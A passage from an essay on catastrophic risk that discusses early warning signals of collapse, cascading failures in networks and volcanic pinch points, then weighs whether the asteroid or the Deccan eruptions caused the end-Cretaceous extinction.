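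Slow recovery is dangerous as well as revealing. Schweitzer (2026), in *Resilience*, gives the example of a small lake stressed by seasonal drought. Its habitat normally recovers when the rain returns, but if recovery takes too long, the next drought arrives before it is complete and the two shocks overlap.

The slowing might also serve as a warning, because it begins before the collapse and can be detected without knowing where the threshold lies. Researchers can rarely push a whole ecosystem or society to see how fast it recovers, so they look at its ordinary ups and downs instead. If small disturbances fade slowly, each measurement will resemble the previous one more closely, and the disturbances will add up to larger swings. In the model, the correlation between measurements one unit of time apart rises from 0.14 at m = 0 to 0.83 at m = −0.38, and the variance increases about tenfold.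 This holds if the disturbances are small and their strength stays the same.

### Do the warnings work?

*Early Warnings of Regime Shift When the Ecosystem Structure Is Unknown* (2012) lists early successes of warning signals with records of past climates, laboratory plankton and the food web of a whole lake. In *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems*, Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2024) found that most warning signals had performed well in the majority of published case studies.

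Most such studies, however, examine systems that went on to change abruptly. Judging whether a warning is useful also requires knowing how often it appears when nothing is about to happen. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, therefore tested the signals on plankton measurements from nine well-studied lakes. Of these series, 44 preceded a critical transition, the kind of collapse in the model above, and 242 did not. The best group of methods classified 71% of the yearly series correctly, and the worst 29%. The uncertainty around the 71% figure was large enough to include 50%, which is no better than tossing a coin.

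One machine-learning program detected 92% of the coming transitions in monthly data, but it also raised false alarms in 80% of the series in which none was coming. At those rates, it would raise about 234 alarms over the 286 series, of which about 40 would be right. A series with an alarm would then have a 17% chance of a transition, compared with 15% across all the series.

Part of the trouble was that few of the lakes behaved like the model. O'Brien and colleagues examined each lake's plant and animal plankton separately and found a critical transition in only four of the 18 communities. Others changed abruptly for different reasons, such as a sudden change in their surroundings, which would not necessarily slow their recovery beforehand.

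Honeybee colonies should be easier to monitor, because a cheap sensor can record a hive's temperature many times a day. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, confirmed that in several models a colony recovers more slowly from disturbances as the death rate of foraging bees approaches the fatal level. In simulations, the signals of this slowing were clear with 27 years of data, but reliable detection required longer and denser records than beekeepers usually have. The signals also appeared in real hives, but they hardly distinguished the colonies that collapsed from those that survived. A fall in average temperature distinguished them slightly better, though still not well.

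Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, explain why the method can fail even with perfect data. It works only if support declines slowly. A very large shock can push a healthy system over the threshold with no warning. Conditions can also change too fast for a system that would have survived the same change at a slower pace. False alarms arise because larger random disturbances, such as more variable weather, also increase the variance. In some systems the valley becomes narrower and steeper as the threshold approaches, so recovery speeds up.

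*Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that in a system with many interacting parts, the usual warning signals may emerge only very close to the tipping point. Even then, they show at best that the system is becoming fragile, not which shock will make it collapse or when.

The best evidence of slowing in human societies comes from the Pueblo farmers. Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021), in *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, used tree rings in the beams of old buildings to count how many trees people felled each year over eight centuries. They took this as a rough measure of confidence in the existing way of life. Before four of five major changes in settlement and culture, each year's felling increasingly resembled the previous year's, as the theory predicts. The researchers estimated a 0.4% probability of so strong a pattern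 arising by chance.

The exception was the most dramatic change, when every remaining farmer left the region around 1285. The signals before it were erratic. The study also looked only at periods that ended in a great change, so it cannot show how often such signals appear without one following. The problem is worse for global civilisation, because we have no other to compare it with. Even beekeepers, who can compare many colonies, struggle to predict which will die.

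### How far a cascade spreads

Suppose that each failure causes R further failures on average. The first failure causes R more, those cause R², and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total, including the first failure, is

1 + R + R² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − R)

The total is 2 at R = 0.5, 10 at R = 0.9 and 100 at R = 0.99. It grows without limit as the system approaches its critical point, as the recovery time does in the threshold model. Cutting R from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the expected damage, but cutting R from 0.5 to 0.4 reduces it by only a sixth.

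Individual cascades vary widely around these averages. If the number of failures that each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, then at R = 0.9 about 41% of cascades end with the first failure. Only about 17% exceed ten failures, but some of those are very long. Decades of minor breakdowns are therefore weak evidence that R is far below 1.

When R is above 1, failure can spread without limit, but many cascades still die out by chance. With the same distribution, about 82% do so at R = 1.1 and about 42% at R = 1.5. Real cascades also stop when nothing is left to break, and R can change as they spread. R rises if each failure puts more strain on whatever still works, and falls if people have time to step in. Schweitzer mentions that central banks slowed the collapse of 2008 by, in effect, gaining time, and that governments let some smaller banks fail.

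A cascade can also pass between systems that each have their own threshold. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) gives examples in which the first system shows warning signs before it collapses, but the second system, which it brings down, shows none.

### Networks that depend on each other

Power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need electricity. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) analyses the effects of such mutual dependence mathematically, using two large networks with random links. Each node has one partner in the other network, and it works only if its partner works and it belongs to the largest connected cluster in its own network.

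If some nodes in the first network fail, their partners in the second fail too. This breaks the second network into pieces, and the nodes outside the largest piece stop working. Their partners in the first network then fail, which breaks up the first network further. Failures pass back and forth until no more nodes are cut off.

A single network with an average of four links per node keeps a large working cluster until about 75% of its nodes have failed at random. Two interdependent networks of this kind collapse once the initial failure exceeds 39%, and they collapse more abruptly. The single network's working cluster shrinks gradually to nothing as the initial failure grows, whereas in the pair about 31% of the nodes still work just below the 39% limit and practically none do just above it. Near the limit, a cascade can slow almost to a halt for many rounds and then destroy both networks,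 so a pause doesn't prove that the danger is over.

Buldyrev and colleagues found that hubs, nodes with very many links, make a single network more robust against random failures but make interdependent networks more vulnerable to them. A hub in one network may rely on a node in another that has few links and is easily cut off. If the average number of links is the same, a network with large hubs also has more of these poorly connected nodes.

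In a real power grid, when a line fails, its current shifts to other lines, and the next line to overload may be hundreds of miles away. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, simulated this with data from the Polish grid, which they linked to a communications network. They let 5% of the nodes fail at random and varied how closely the two networks were linked.

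In a model like that of Buldyrev and colleagues, closer links always made the outcome worse. In two of the three more realistic models, closer links improved it, because the control centre could see which lines were overloaded and reduce supply or demand before those lines failed. This was true even in the one where power cuts could disable the communications equipment. Closer links made the outcome worse in the third model, in which every communications failure immediately shut down the part of the grid it served. Korkali and colleagues regard such a system as poorly designed, and recommend backup power for critical equipment.

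### When connections carry help

Trade and aid can keep a local disaster from becoming fatal. Suppose ten regions can each survive losing up to 5 units of food, and they agree to share all losses equally. If one region loses 30 units, each loses 3 after sharing and all ten survive, although the affected region would have collapsed alone. But if one region loses 60 units, each loses 6 and all ten collapse, whereas nine would have survived without the agreement.

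Arnscheidt and colleagues illustrate the same trade-off with a hundred ladders leaning against a wall. Tying them together makes each one much less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once. Connections therefore tend to make small disasters rarer and the largest ones larger. In ordinary years, people would mainly see the benefit.

The regions could keep most of that benefit by capping what each must give. If no region gave more than 4 units, they could still cover a loss of 30. After a loss of 60, the nine others would give a total of 36 units, leaving the affected region 24 short. That region would collapse, but the others would survive.

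### Moderate eruptions in the wrong places

Mani, Tzachor and Cole (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk From Low Magnitude Volcanic Eruptions*, argue that the danger from a volcano depends on both the size of the eruption and what people have built nearby. Volcanologists rate eruptions on the Volcanic Explosivity Index, on which each step up usually means about ten times as much erupted material. Research on global catastrophes has concentrated on levels 7 and 8, but Mani and colleagues look at levels 3 to 6 and identify seven "pinch points" where important infrastructure lies within reach of active volcanoes.

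| Pinch point | Volcanoes | What an eruption could disrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Tatun group | The port of Taipei and the power supply of TSMC, which makes over 90% of the most advanced computer chips |
| Border of China and North Korea | Paektu | Flights from Seoul to Osaka and Tokyo, and shipping in the Sea of Japan |
| Luzon Strait | Pinatubo, Taal, Mayon and others | Shipping and at least 17 undersea cables |
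| Strait of Malacca | Sinabung, Toba, Merapi | A sea route for 40% of world trade, and flights around Singapore and Kuala Lumpur |
| Mediterranean | Vesuvius, Santorini, Campi Flegrei | Undersea cables, ports, the Suez Canal and European flights |
| North Atlantic | Katla, Hekla, Grímsvötn | Flights between London and New York |
| Pacific Northwest | Rainier, Baker, Glacier Peak | Seattle's airports and seaports |

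The main historical example is the 2010 eruption of Eyjafjallajökull in Iceland, which was only a level 4 on the Volcanic Explosivity Index. Its ash closed European airspace and cost the world economy about $5 billion. The 1991 eruption of Pinatubo in the Philippines was a hundred times larger but cost only about $740 million in 2021 dollars. Money is an incomplete measure of the harm, since Pinatubo killed hundreds of people, while the Icelandic ash mainly stranded travellers and delayed goods.

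In another precedent, a 2006 earthquake off Taiwan set off underwater landslides that cut nine undersea cables in the Luzon Strait. The damage cost Hong Kong up to 80% of its communications capacity and widely disrupted financial markets. Eleven ships took 49 days to repair the cables. An eruption could cause similar landslides.

The largest estimates come from models of level 6 eruptions. An eruption of Merapi in Java that closed the airspace of Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore could reduce world output by up to 2.51 trillion dollars over five years. An eruption of Mount Rainier that closed airspace across the northern United States and parts of Canada could reduce it by up to 7.63 trillion. The Rainier loss would be a severe shock, but equal to only about 1.5% of what the world produces in five years.

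Mani and colleagues define global catastrophic risk loosely, to cover events that might damage human welfare worldwide. None of their examples comes close to killing 10% of humanity. In the cases that have happened, people rerouted traffic, repaired cables and reopened airports, and the cascade stopped. Mani and colleagues make a good case that an eruption's location can matter more for the world economy than its size, but they don't show that a moderate eruption could bring down civilisation.

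If a cascade ever caused an existential catastrophe in an otherwise healthy world, it would be a one-hit catastrophe, even though the trigger was small. The trigger would be a last straw if, for example, a war had already closed the alternative routes and emptied the food stores, and the world would otherwise have pulled through.

### Was it the trigger or the weakness?

Schweitzer describes a bridge that slowly erodes, unnoticed, until an earthquake destroys it. If a sound bridge would have survived the earthquake, and the eroded bridge would have stood without it, both the erosion and the earthquake were necessary for the collapse. Which one people call the cause depends on what they want to explain. The earthquake explains why the bridge fell on that day, and the erosion explains why it fell when a newer bridge nearby did not.

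Scheffer and colleagues used tree rings to estimate how much of the Pueblo land had weather suitable for growing maize each year. Bad spells occurred in every period, usually without a collapse. Two periods ended during poor harvests, but people had come through worse ones earlier. In a third, building declined before the drought that might have explained it. Weather alone therefore cannot explain the timing of these changes, and growing weakness may plausibly explain why people could no longer cope. The final departure may have been different, because the climate worsened severely at the time and there was no clear sign of slowing recovery.

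Arnscheidt and colleagues see broad agreement among researchers that a particular hazard may start a collapse, but that processes inside the system carry it through. The hazard still matters, because even a vulnerable system may not collapse without a trigger.

Attempts to divide the blame often go wrong because the shares need not add up to 100%. Suppose that a society has the following chances of collapse in a given year (the numbers are invented):

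| | No shock | Shock |
|---|---|---|
| Strong society | 0% | 1% |
| Weakened society | 2% | 20% |

In a year with both the weakness and the shock, the risk is 20%. Without the shock it would have been 2%, so the shock accounts for 90% of the risk. Without the weakness it would have been 1%, so the weakness accounts for 95%. The shares add up to 185% because both include the 17 percentage points of risk that require the weakness and the shock together.

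Splitting those 17 points equally makes the shares add up to 100%, with 52.5% for the weakness and 47.5% for the shock. These shares may be reasonable for dividing a bill for damages, but they are the wrong figures for deciding what to prevent. A reader told that the shock was responsible for 47.5% of the risk might conclude that removing the shock would leave more than half of it, when it would leave only a tenth.

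### Stop the trigger or repair the weakness?

Either preventing a shock or making the system harder to tip can avert a given collapse, but the benefits may last for very different lengths of time. In the threshold model with m = −0.38, a shock large enough to tip the system came once in 11 years on average. Preventing one such shock and changing nothing else would gain about 11 years on average before the next. Halving the frequency of all shocks would double the average wait to about 23 years. Raising m to −0.30 instead would lengthen it to 200 years.

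The delay can still help if people use it to repair the system. If repairs take five years and the system stays at its weakest throughout, there is a 64% chance that no fatal shock arrives before they are finished. A government facing an immediate crisis might therefore reasonably deal with the trigger first, if it then makes the repairs. If support is already below −0.385 and nobody restores it, stopping triggers helps even less, because the system will collapse without one.

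Triggers deserve more attention when no other event is likely to have the same effect. Many droughts might topple a weak state, so preventing the damage from one may achieve little in the long run. A nuclear war is much rarer, and few other events could do as much damage. In the model, a shock larger than 1 would tip the system even at m = 0, so repairing earlier damage would not be enough. People would have to prevent the shock or make the system stronger than it was before that damage.

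## The extinction of the dinosaurs as a test case

About 66 million years ago, at the end of the Cretaceous period, roughly three-quarters of the species on Earth died out, including all the dinosaurs except birds. At almost the same time, an asteroid about ten kilometres across struck what is now the Yucatán Peninsula in Mexico. Most researchers think the asteroid caused the extinction, so it seems to be the strongest candidate in Earth's history for a catastrophe caused by a single event.

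Simon Beard and Lauren Holt, who study existential risk, and the palaeontologist Paul Upchurch argue in *Catastrophic failure of Earth's global systems* (2019) that it is too simple to say a single "bad thing" fell from a clear sky and everything died. Volcanoes in India were pouring out over a million cubic kilometres of lava at around the same time, and sea levels were falling fast. Ecosystems on land had also changed in ways that made them more fragile. At other times, similarly dramatic events seem to have done much less harm. The three conclude that interconnected global systems failed, and that asking which single threat to humanity is the most worrying may be the wrong question.

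Their article combines two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that the harm spread through global systems, from the darkened sky to the plants and then to the animals that ate them. Hardly anyone disputes this, but a single blow can start such a chain. The second is that the asteroid would not have caused the extinction in a healthy world. Only this claim would make the extinction multi-hit. Eruptions or ecological changes might have already weakened life on Earth, or the eruptions themselves might have caused many of the deaths.

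### How the impact killed

The asteroid left traces around the world. A thin layer of clay from the end of the Cretaceous contains unusual amounts of iridium, a metal that is rare in the Earth's crust but more common in asteroids. *Unraveling the Cretaceous-Paleogene boundary event across the Gulf of Mexico* recounts that researchers first found this iridium-rich clay in Italy, Denmark and New Zealand. The layer also contains quartz grains deformed by enormous pressure, and tsunamis left deposits around the Gulf of Mexico. The crater, Chicxulub, lies buried under Yucatán. The best dates put the impact and the extinction within about 32,000 years of each other.

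Heat, shock waves and tsunamis killed animals near the crater, though apparently not all of them. *Night lizards survived the Cretaceous–Palaeogene mass extinction near the asteroid impact* describes a family of small reptiles that seems to have lived in the region ever since. Farther away, darkness was probably the main cause of death. The impact threw up pulverised rock, sulphur and soot, which spread around the world and blocked the sun.

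Researchers disagree about which of these did the most harm. In 2023 Cem Berk Senel and colleagues measured very fine dust from a site in North Dakota and used the measurements in a climate model. They estimated that the dust could have stayed in the air for up to 15 years and stopped photosynthesis for almost two years. Others blame soot. Some of it came from wildfires, whose extent is uncertain, and some may have come from oil-bearing rock that burned when the asteroid hit it.

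How unlucky the dinosaurs were depends on what caused the darkness. Kunio Kaiho and Naga Oshima, in *Site of asteroid impact changed the history of life on Earth*, suggest that the main cause of the extinction was soot from oil-bearing rock at the impact site. Few places had enough of this rock, so they estimate that an asteroid of this size hitting a random spot would have had only about a 13% chance of causing a mass extinction. If ordinary rock dust did most of the damage, the location would have mattered less. Even if they are right, the extinction still came from a single blow, which the rock made bigger, because the rock had done no harm before the asteroid arrived.

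The most direct test of whether darkness was enough is a simulation of ocean plankton, the drifting organisms at the bottom of the marine food chain. In *Darkness and body size shaped end-Cretaceous marine extinction patterns*, Ying, Monteiro and colleagues (2026) began with 112 types of plankton that differed in size and in how they fed. Of these, 99 formed lasting populations in a simulated Late Cretaceous ocean. The researchers then dimmed the sun, added a large pulse of carbon dioxide and scattered nutrients from the debris.

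In the simulation, the average sea surface temperature fell from 26.4 °C to 12.3 °C within three years, and plankton growth by photosynthesis almost stopped. A type of plankton counted as extinct when its total mass fell below that of a single individual. By this rule, 78% of the types died out, and only very small plankton survived. The worst-hit group was the planktic foraminifera, tiny shelled organisms that drift in the water. All of them died out in the simulation, and nearly all did in reality.

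When Ying and colleagues simulated each cause separately, reduced sunlight alone reproduced most of the extinctions. The loss of light mattered much more than the cold, except at high latitudes, and the carbon dioxide made almost no difference. The simulated ocean was undisturbed before the impact, so the simulation tests what the asteroid would have done to a healthy world.

The simulation has several weaknesses. It leaves out the effects of acid on shells, and it covers types of plankton rather than species. Its match with the fossils also depends on the extinction rule. When the researchers used the same threshold for plankton of every size, the simulated survivors no longer resembled the real ones. The simulation also covers only the ocean, so it provides no evidence about what happened to land animals such as *Triceratops*.

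### Twenty-five per cent or seventy

The lava in India forms the Deccan Traps, a stack of flows about three kilometres thick in places. Lava rarely kills much beyond the area it covers, but the gases released with it spread around the world. Volcanic sulphur causes acid rain and cools the planet for a few years, while carbon dioxide can warm it for many thousands of years.

If the eruptions weakened life before the asteroid struck, they must have released much of their gas by then. Geologists have given almost opposite answers about how much of the lava erupted before the impact.

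| | Share of the lava before the extinction | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Renne and colleagues (2015) | about 30% | Argon dating |
| Sprain and colleagues (2019) | about 25% | Argon dating |
| Kale and colleagues (2025) | about 70% | Lava volumes, magnetism and fossils from several regions |

In *State shift in Deccan volcanism at the Cretaceous-Paleogene boundary*, Renne, Sprain and colleagues (2015) found that the eruptions became larger and more episodic within about 50,000 years of the impact. They suggested that the shock of the impact might have caused this change, in which case the two disasters were not independent. The eruptions had already begun, though, so the asteroid could only have intensified them. Four years later, in *The eruptive tempo of Deccan volcanism in relation to the Cretaceous-Paleogene boundary*, Sprain, Renne and colleagues again placed most of the lava after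 the extinction. Another team, publishing in the same issue of *Science*, dated zircon crystals and found four large pulses of eruption, with high rates both before and after the extinction. Science News covered the disagreement in *Dueling dates for a huge eruption reignite the debate over dinosaurs' death*.

The case for early eruptions strengthened in November 2025, when Kale, Upasani and colleagues published *Spatio-temporal volume recalibration shows Deccan volcanism caused Terminal Cretaceous Mass Extinction*. A blog summary, *Reassessing the contribution of the Deccan Traps volcanism* (2025), explains their method. Earlier geologists had matched lava flows across India by their chemistry, which Kale and colleagues argued was unreliable because different parts of the Traps had different histories. They compiled more than 80 sections of rock and dated each region's flows from their magnetism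 and from fossils in the sediments between them. They concluded that much of the lava others had placed after the extinction was older.

Their title goes further than their abstract, which says that the gases "set the stage" for the extinction. On the mailing list where Ben Creisler posted the abstract, the geoscientist Stephen Poropat called the title "highly misleading" for this reason. Accounts of the full paper also differ. According to the blog summary, Kale and colleagues consider the eruptions the main cause. *Deccan Volcanism And Mass Extinction* (2026), a critical review on another geology blog, reports them as saying that the asteroid destroyed ecosystems that were already unstable.

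Their dates, even if right, create a problem for the view that the eruptions caused most of the extinctions. The more lava erupted before the asteroid struck, the harder it is to explain why so few species died out during that time. If Sprain and colleagues are right, most of the lava erupted too late to have weakened life before the impact.

### Three hundred thousand years of gas

Even enormous eruptions can be fairly gentle if they are spread over 300,000 years. Kale and colleagues put the total volume of the Deccan Traps at about 1.5 million cubic kilometres. If 70% of that erupted in the last 300,000 years of the Cretaceous, the average was about 3.5 cubic kilometres a year. Mount St. Helens produced about one cubic kilometre in 1980, according to Eos. *Reassessing the contribution of the Deccan Traps volcanism* also gives their estimates of the gases released over the same period, which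 are 4,200 billion tonnes of carbon and 1,300 billion tonnes of sulphur. That is about 14 million tonnes of carbon and four million tonnes of sulphur a year. People now release about 700 times as much carbon each year by burning fossil fuels, and Pinatubo emitted roughly twice as much sulphur in 1991.

These averages don't show how gas emissions varied over time. If most of the gas came out in short bursts, with long quiet periods between them, each burst could have done serious damage. But ecosystems would also have had time to recover between bursts, so the asteroid would have had to hit during or soon after one to strike them at their weakest.

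The climate record suggests that it didn't. A 2025 conference abstract, *Short- and Long-term carbon cycle and climate responses*, reports that the climate warmed by about 2 °C around 250,000 years before the extinction, when the main eruptions began, and then cooled. According to *Deccan Volcanism And Mass Extinction*, the cooling lasted for the final 150,000 years of the Cretaceous, even though the volcanoes were still active. Fresh lava reacts with carbon dioxide as it weathers, so the rock may have removed the gas from the air about as fast as the eruptions added it. Seawater became more acidic during the warming, but its chemistry was back to normal by 200,000 years before the extinction.

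There were also shorter temperature swings. In 2024 Lauren O'Connor and colleagues reconstructed temperatures from molecules preserved in ancient American peat. They found a cold spell of about 5 °C some 30,000 years before the impact, probably caused by volcanic sulphur. Temperatures had recovered by roughly 20,000 years before the impact, and the variety of flowering plants did not decline until the mass extinction. The cold spell therefore seems to have ended much too early to combine with the impact in causing the extinction.

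Hull, Bornemann and colleagues came to a similar view in 2020, after comparing records of temperature and ocean carbon with models of the eruptions. Heidelberg University's *Asteroid Triggered Mass Extinction at End of Cretaceous Period* reports that their findings support the impact as the sole cause, though volcanism affected the climate before and after the impact.

Alexander Cox and Brenhin Keller made the strongest recent argument for the other side in 2023. They worked backwards from chemical records in ocean sediments, using a computer to search for the emissions that best explained them. They concluded that gases from the Deccan Traps could account for the changes in climate and carbon without a large contribution from the asteroid.

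But this method is much better at detecting long eruptions than brief darkness. Ying and colleagues point out that sediment records from this time often average over several thousand years. In their simulation, plankton growth collapsed, then recovered within years once the light returned. A sample that blends three dark years with 3,000 ordinary ones would hardly show the darkness, even if it had killed most of the species in the ocean. Cox and Keller's result is therefore good evidence about where the gases came from, but much weaker evidence about what killed the animals.

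### Each disaster without the other

Alfio Alessandro Chiarenza and colleagues simulated the two disasters separately and together in *Asteroid impact, not volcanism, caused the end-Cretaceous dinosaur extinction* (2020). They used a climate model to work out how temperature and rainfall would have changed, and fossils to estimate which climates dinosaurs could live in. They then mapped how much suitable habitat each disaster would have left.

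Earlier work had suggested that the impact dimmed sunlight by 5% to 20%. According to Eos, dimming in this range cooled the simulated planet by 10 °C to 70 °C, and recovery took decades. At a dimming of 15% or more, no habitat suitable for dinosaurs remained on Earth. Volcanic sulphur cooled the planet by up to about 10 °C in the simulations, but dinosaurs could still have lived near the equator. Volcanic carbon dioxide warmed the planet by a few degrees, which expanded their habitat.

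The conclusion that the asteroid caused the extinction therefore depends on how dark it became. If the dimming was near the bottom of the range, some places would have stayed warm enough for dinosaurs. The highest estimates of cooling are also far larger than those from other research, such as the 14 °C drop at the sea surface in the plankton model, although land would have cooled more than water. But the habitat maps cover only climate. Dinosaurs in a warm valley would still have starved if the plants there had stopped growing, so the maps may understate the harm the impact could have done.

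The simulations of the volcanoes have a different weakness, because nobody knows exactly how much gas the eruptions emitted, in what proportions or how quickly. The researchers tried several scenarios, and none of them came close to removing all the habitat. They even think that volcanic warming may have offset some of the cold after the impact and saved some species, rather than adding a second hit.

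### Were the dinosaurs already dying out?

Besides volcanoes, a decline lasting millions of years may have weakened the dinosaurs before the asteroid finished them off.

Condamine, Guinot and colleagues (2021), in *Dinosaur biodiversity declined well before the asteroid impact*, analysed more than 1,600 fossil finds from 247 species in six well-known families. They used a statistical method that estimates how often species arose and died out, while allowing for gaps in the fossil record. From about 76 million years ago, species died out faster than new ones appeared. By the time of the impact, horned dinosaurs had fallen from about 15 species to two, duck-billed dinosaurs from about 20 to 13, and tyrannosaurs to just one, *Tyrannosaurus rex*.

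They link this decline to long-term cooling of the climate and to the loss of plant-eating species, which other dinosaurs depended on. Changing sea levels, which Beard, Holt and Upchurch include among the disasters of the time, had the least support of any cause they tested. The Deccan eruptions cannot have started the decline, because their main phase began almost ten million years later. If cold was the problem, warming from volcanic carbon dioxide might even have helped the dinosaurs.

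A decline this slow could not have caused the dinosaurs' sudden extinction. A fall from 15 species to two in ten million years means that the number of horned dinosaur species halved about every three and a half million years. At that rate, the group would have lost less than 1% of its species in the last 30,000 years before the impact. The decline might explain why so few species remained, but it doesn't explain why they all vanished at once.

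It isn't clear that dinosaurs were in decline before the extinction. In *Dinosaur diversification rates were not in decline prior to the K-Pg boundary*, Bonsor, Barrett and colleagues (2020) re-examined an earlier claim that new dinosaur species had been appearing more and more slowly since the middle of the Cretaceous. (The K-Pg boundary is the end of the Cretaceous.) They fitted three models of how new species arose to 909 versions of the dinosaur family tree, each under three assumptions about the starting point. Only 19% of the 2,727 results clearly favoured a continuing downturn. In another 36%, a downturn fitted about as well as an early slowdown followed by a steady rate. Bonsor and colleagues thought the earlier researchers had counted too many of these ties as evidence of decline.

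Four years later, Allen, Volkova Oliveira and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic phylodynamic models do not provide conclusive evidence*, applied two other models to dinosaur family trees. For the three largest trees, one model gave a probability of at least 94% that dinosaur diversity was falling in the Late Cretaceous, while the other gave about 98% or more that it was rising.

The contradiction comes largely from how the models treat the fossils. Palaeontologists have found an unusually large number of dinosaurs from the last part of the Cretaceous. In the model that produced a decline, the number of fossils is unrelated to the number of species alive at the time. In the other, many fossils can mean either that there were many species or that more of them left remains, and these two explanations are hard to separate. Allen and colleagues conclude that the available trees cannot settle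 the matter. Their last time interval also covers almost 24 million years, so we can learn little from either result about the final few hundred thousand years.

The evidence also depends on where people have looked for fossils. Most of what we know about the last dinosaurs comes from North America, and even there the record is patchy. A separate study by Chiarenza and colleagues, *Ecological niche modelling does not support climatically-driven dinosaur diversity decline*, found no sign that the dinosaurs' habitat in North America was deteriorating before the impact. The apparent loss of species may partly reflect a loss of places where bones could fossilise. Rare animals also seem to disappear earlier than they did, because the last fossil we find is seldom from the last animal that lived.

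In 2025 Andrew Flynn and colleagues dated dinosaur-bearing rocks in New Mexico to roughly the last 380,000 years before the impact. The dinosaurs there were diverse and differed from those living farther north at the same time. In the Hell Creek Formation, in Montana and the Dakotas, dinosaur fossils are about as common near the boundary as lower down, and the highest are within tens of centimetres of it. These finds count strongly against the idea that dinosaurs were already nearly gone when the impact came, though they come from one continent and cannot rule out a mild decline elsewhere.

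Marine fossils give a better record because sediment builds up more steadily in the sea. *Deccan Volcanism And Mass Extinction* reviews studies of foraminifera, ammonites, clams, snails and other groups. It finds no rise in extinctions during the last few hundred thousand years of the Cretaceous, though some plankton became smaller, species that tolerate stress became more common, and other species moved to cooler water. *Paleoenvironmental implications of Deccan volcanism* (2025) also describes signs of acid rain and unstable rainfall as the eruptions intensified. The eruptions evidently stressed some living things, but little suggests that ecosystems worldwide were close to collapse.

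Even a real decline would not have meant that the dinosaurs were heading for extinction. They seem to have gone through comparable declines before and then diversified again (Mannion 2024, *The spatiotemporal distribution of Mesozoic dinosaur diversity*). Most studies also leave out birds, which make up about 15% of known Mesozoic dinosaur species.

### The same number of species, more loosely held together

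An ecosystem can have a dangerous weakness that a count of its species doesn't show. Suppose two valleys each have ten predator species. In the first valley every predator hunts three kinds of prey, and in the second each depends on just one. If half the prey species disappear at random, a predator has a 12.5% chance of losing all its food in the first valley and a 50% chance in the second.

Mitchell, Roopnarine and Angielczyk (2012), in *Late Cretaceous restructuring of terrestrial communities facilitated the end-Cretaceous mass extinction*, looked for this kind of weakness in 17 North American food webs. Seven dated from the last two million years before the impact, and ten from the 13 million years before that. The researchers simulated a loss of plant growth in each and counted how many animals died out. The later communities suffered more extinctions when the loss was moderate and collapsed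 sooner as it increased. Mitchell says in UChicago News' *Ancient ecosystem's vulnerability to catastrophe contributed to dinosaur extinction* that the extinction in North America was more severe because of how these communities were organised.

This is the best evidence that life on land had become more fragile, and it holds even if the number of species hadn't fallen. How much the fragility mattered depends on the size of the blow, as the two invented valleys show.

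| Share of prey species lost | Predator with three kinds of prey loses all its food | Predator with one kind of prey loses all its food |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 50% |
| 80% | 51% | 80% |
| 95% | 86% | 95% |
| 99% | 97% | 99% |

When half the prey species disappear, the specialised predators are four times as likely to starve. When 99% disappear, the difference is tiny. The palaeontologists David Fastovsky and Antoine Bercovici, quoted in *Deccan Volcanism And Mass Extinction*, make a similar argument about the impact. They say the asteroid obliterated some regions and shocked the rest so severely that it would not have mattered whether ecosystems were weak or healthy, so the impact was not a last straw.

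They may overstate the point, since a quarter of species survived and conditions must have been less deadly in some places than in others. A sturdier food web could have saved more animals in the less deadly places. But weak food webs on land in North America cannot explain why most plankton died too.

The food webs were fragile, but they had been that way for a very long time, and the animals in them were living normally. These communities were vulnerable but at their ordinary strength, so their fragility would not count as earlier damage, and the asteroid would still have been a single hit.

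### Press and pulse

In a 2008 paper, Nan Crystal Arens and Ian West proposed a general version of the view that the asteroid was not enough on its own to cause the extinction. Ecologists distinguish between a pulse, a sudden disturbance that kills many organisms at once, and a press, which puts populations under stress for many generations. An asteroid impact is a pulse, while long eruptions, climate change and changes in sea level are presses. Arens and West suggested that the greatest extinctions require both, because the press weakens populations and the pulse then wipes them out.

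One study divided the last 250 million years into 73 intervals and compared the proportion of genera (groups of closely related species) that died out in each. Unusually high extinction was most common in intervals with both huge eruptions and an impact. Neither eruptions nor impacts alone made a statistically significant difference.

However, the intervals average about three and a half million years, so an eruption and an impact in the same interval could have been a million years apart, long enough for any damage to heal. Few intervals had both, and the end of the Cretaceous is by far the most important of them, so the pattern comes partly from the case it is supposed to explain.

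Still, Gerta Keller (2014), who has long argued that the Deccan Traps caused the extinction, points out that no other great mass extinction coincides with both a giant impact and giant eruptions. A rough calculation shows why this is some evidence that the asteroid needed the volcanoes. There have been about a dozen great lava provinces in the last 300 million years. If the main eruptions of each lasted a million years, such eruptions were under way about 4% of the time. An asteroid that could cause a mass extinction alone would then have had only a 4% chance of striking during such eruptions. If it could cause a mass extinction only with their help, any extinction it caused would have to coincide with them. The coincidence therefore favours the idea that the asteroid needed the volcanoes, by 25 to 1.

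That figure must be weighed against the rest of the evidence. If the eruptions had made life more vulnerable to the asteroid, ecosystems should have been in poor condition when it struck, but the sea had largely recovered from the earlier warming. The simulations should also have shown the asteroid doing much less harm to an undamaged world, and they didn't. Together, these results seem to me to count against the idea strongly enough to outweigh the 25 to 1, though nobody has calculated this.

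The broader version of the theory is harder to test. If climate change and changes in sea level also count as presses, a press is under way much of the time. If that were 60% of the time, a pulse would usually coincide with a press by chance alone, and finding the two together would favour the theory by less than 2 to 1.

### Other extinctions, and impacts that caused none

The worst mass extinction, at the end of the Permian period about 252 million years ago, killed about 90% of species. Beard, Holt and Upchurch associate it with at least seven potentially catastrophic events, including eruptions in Siberia, methane from the sea floor, stagnant ocean currents and falling oxygen. Given so many events, they find the survival of 10% of species more surprising than the loss of the rest.

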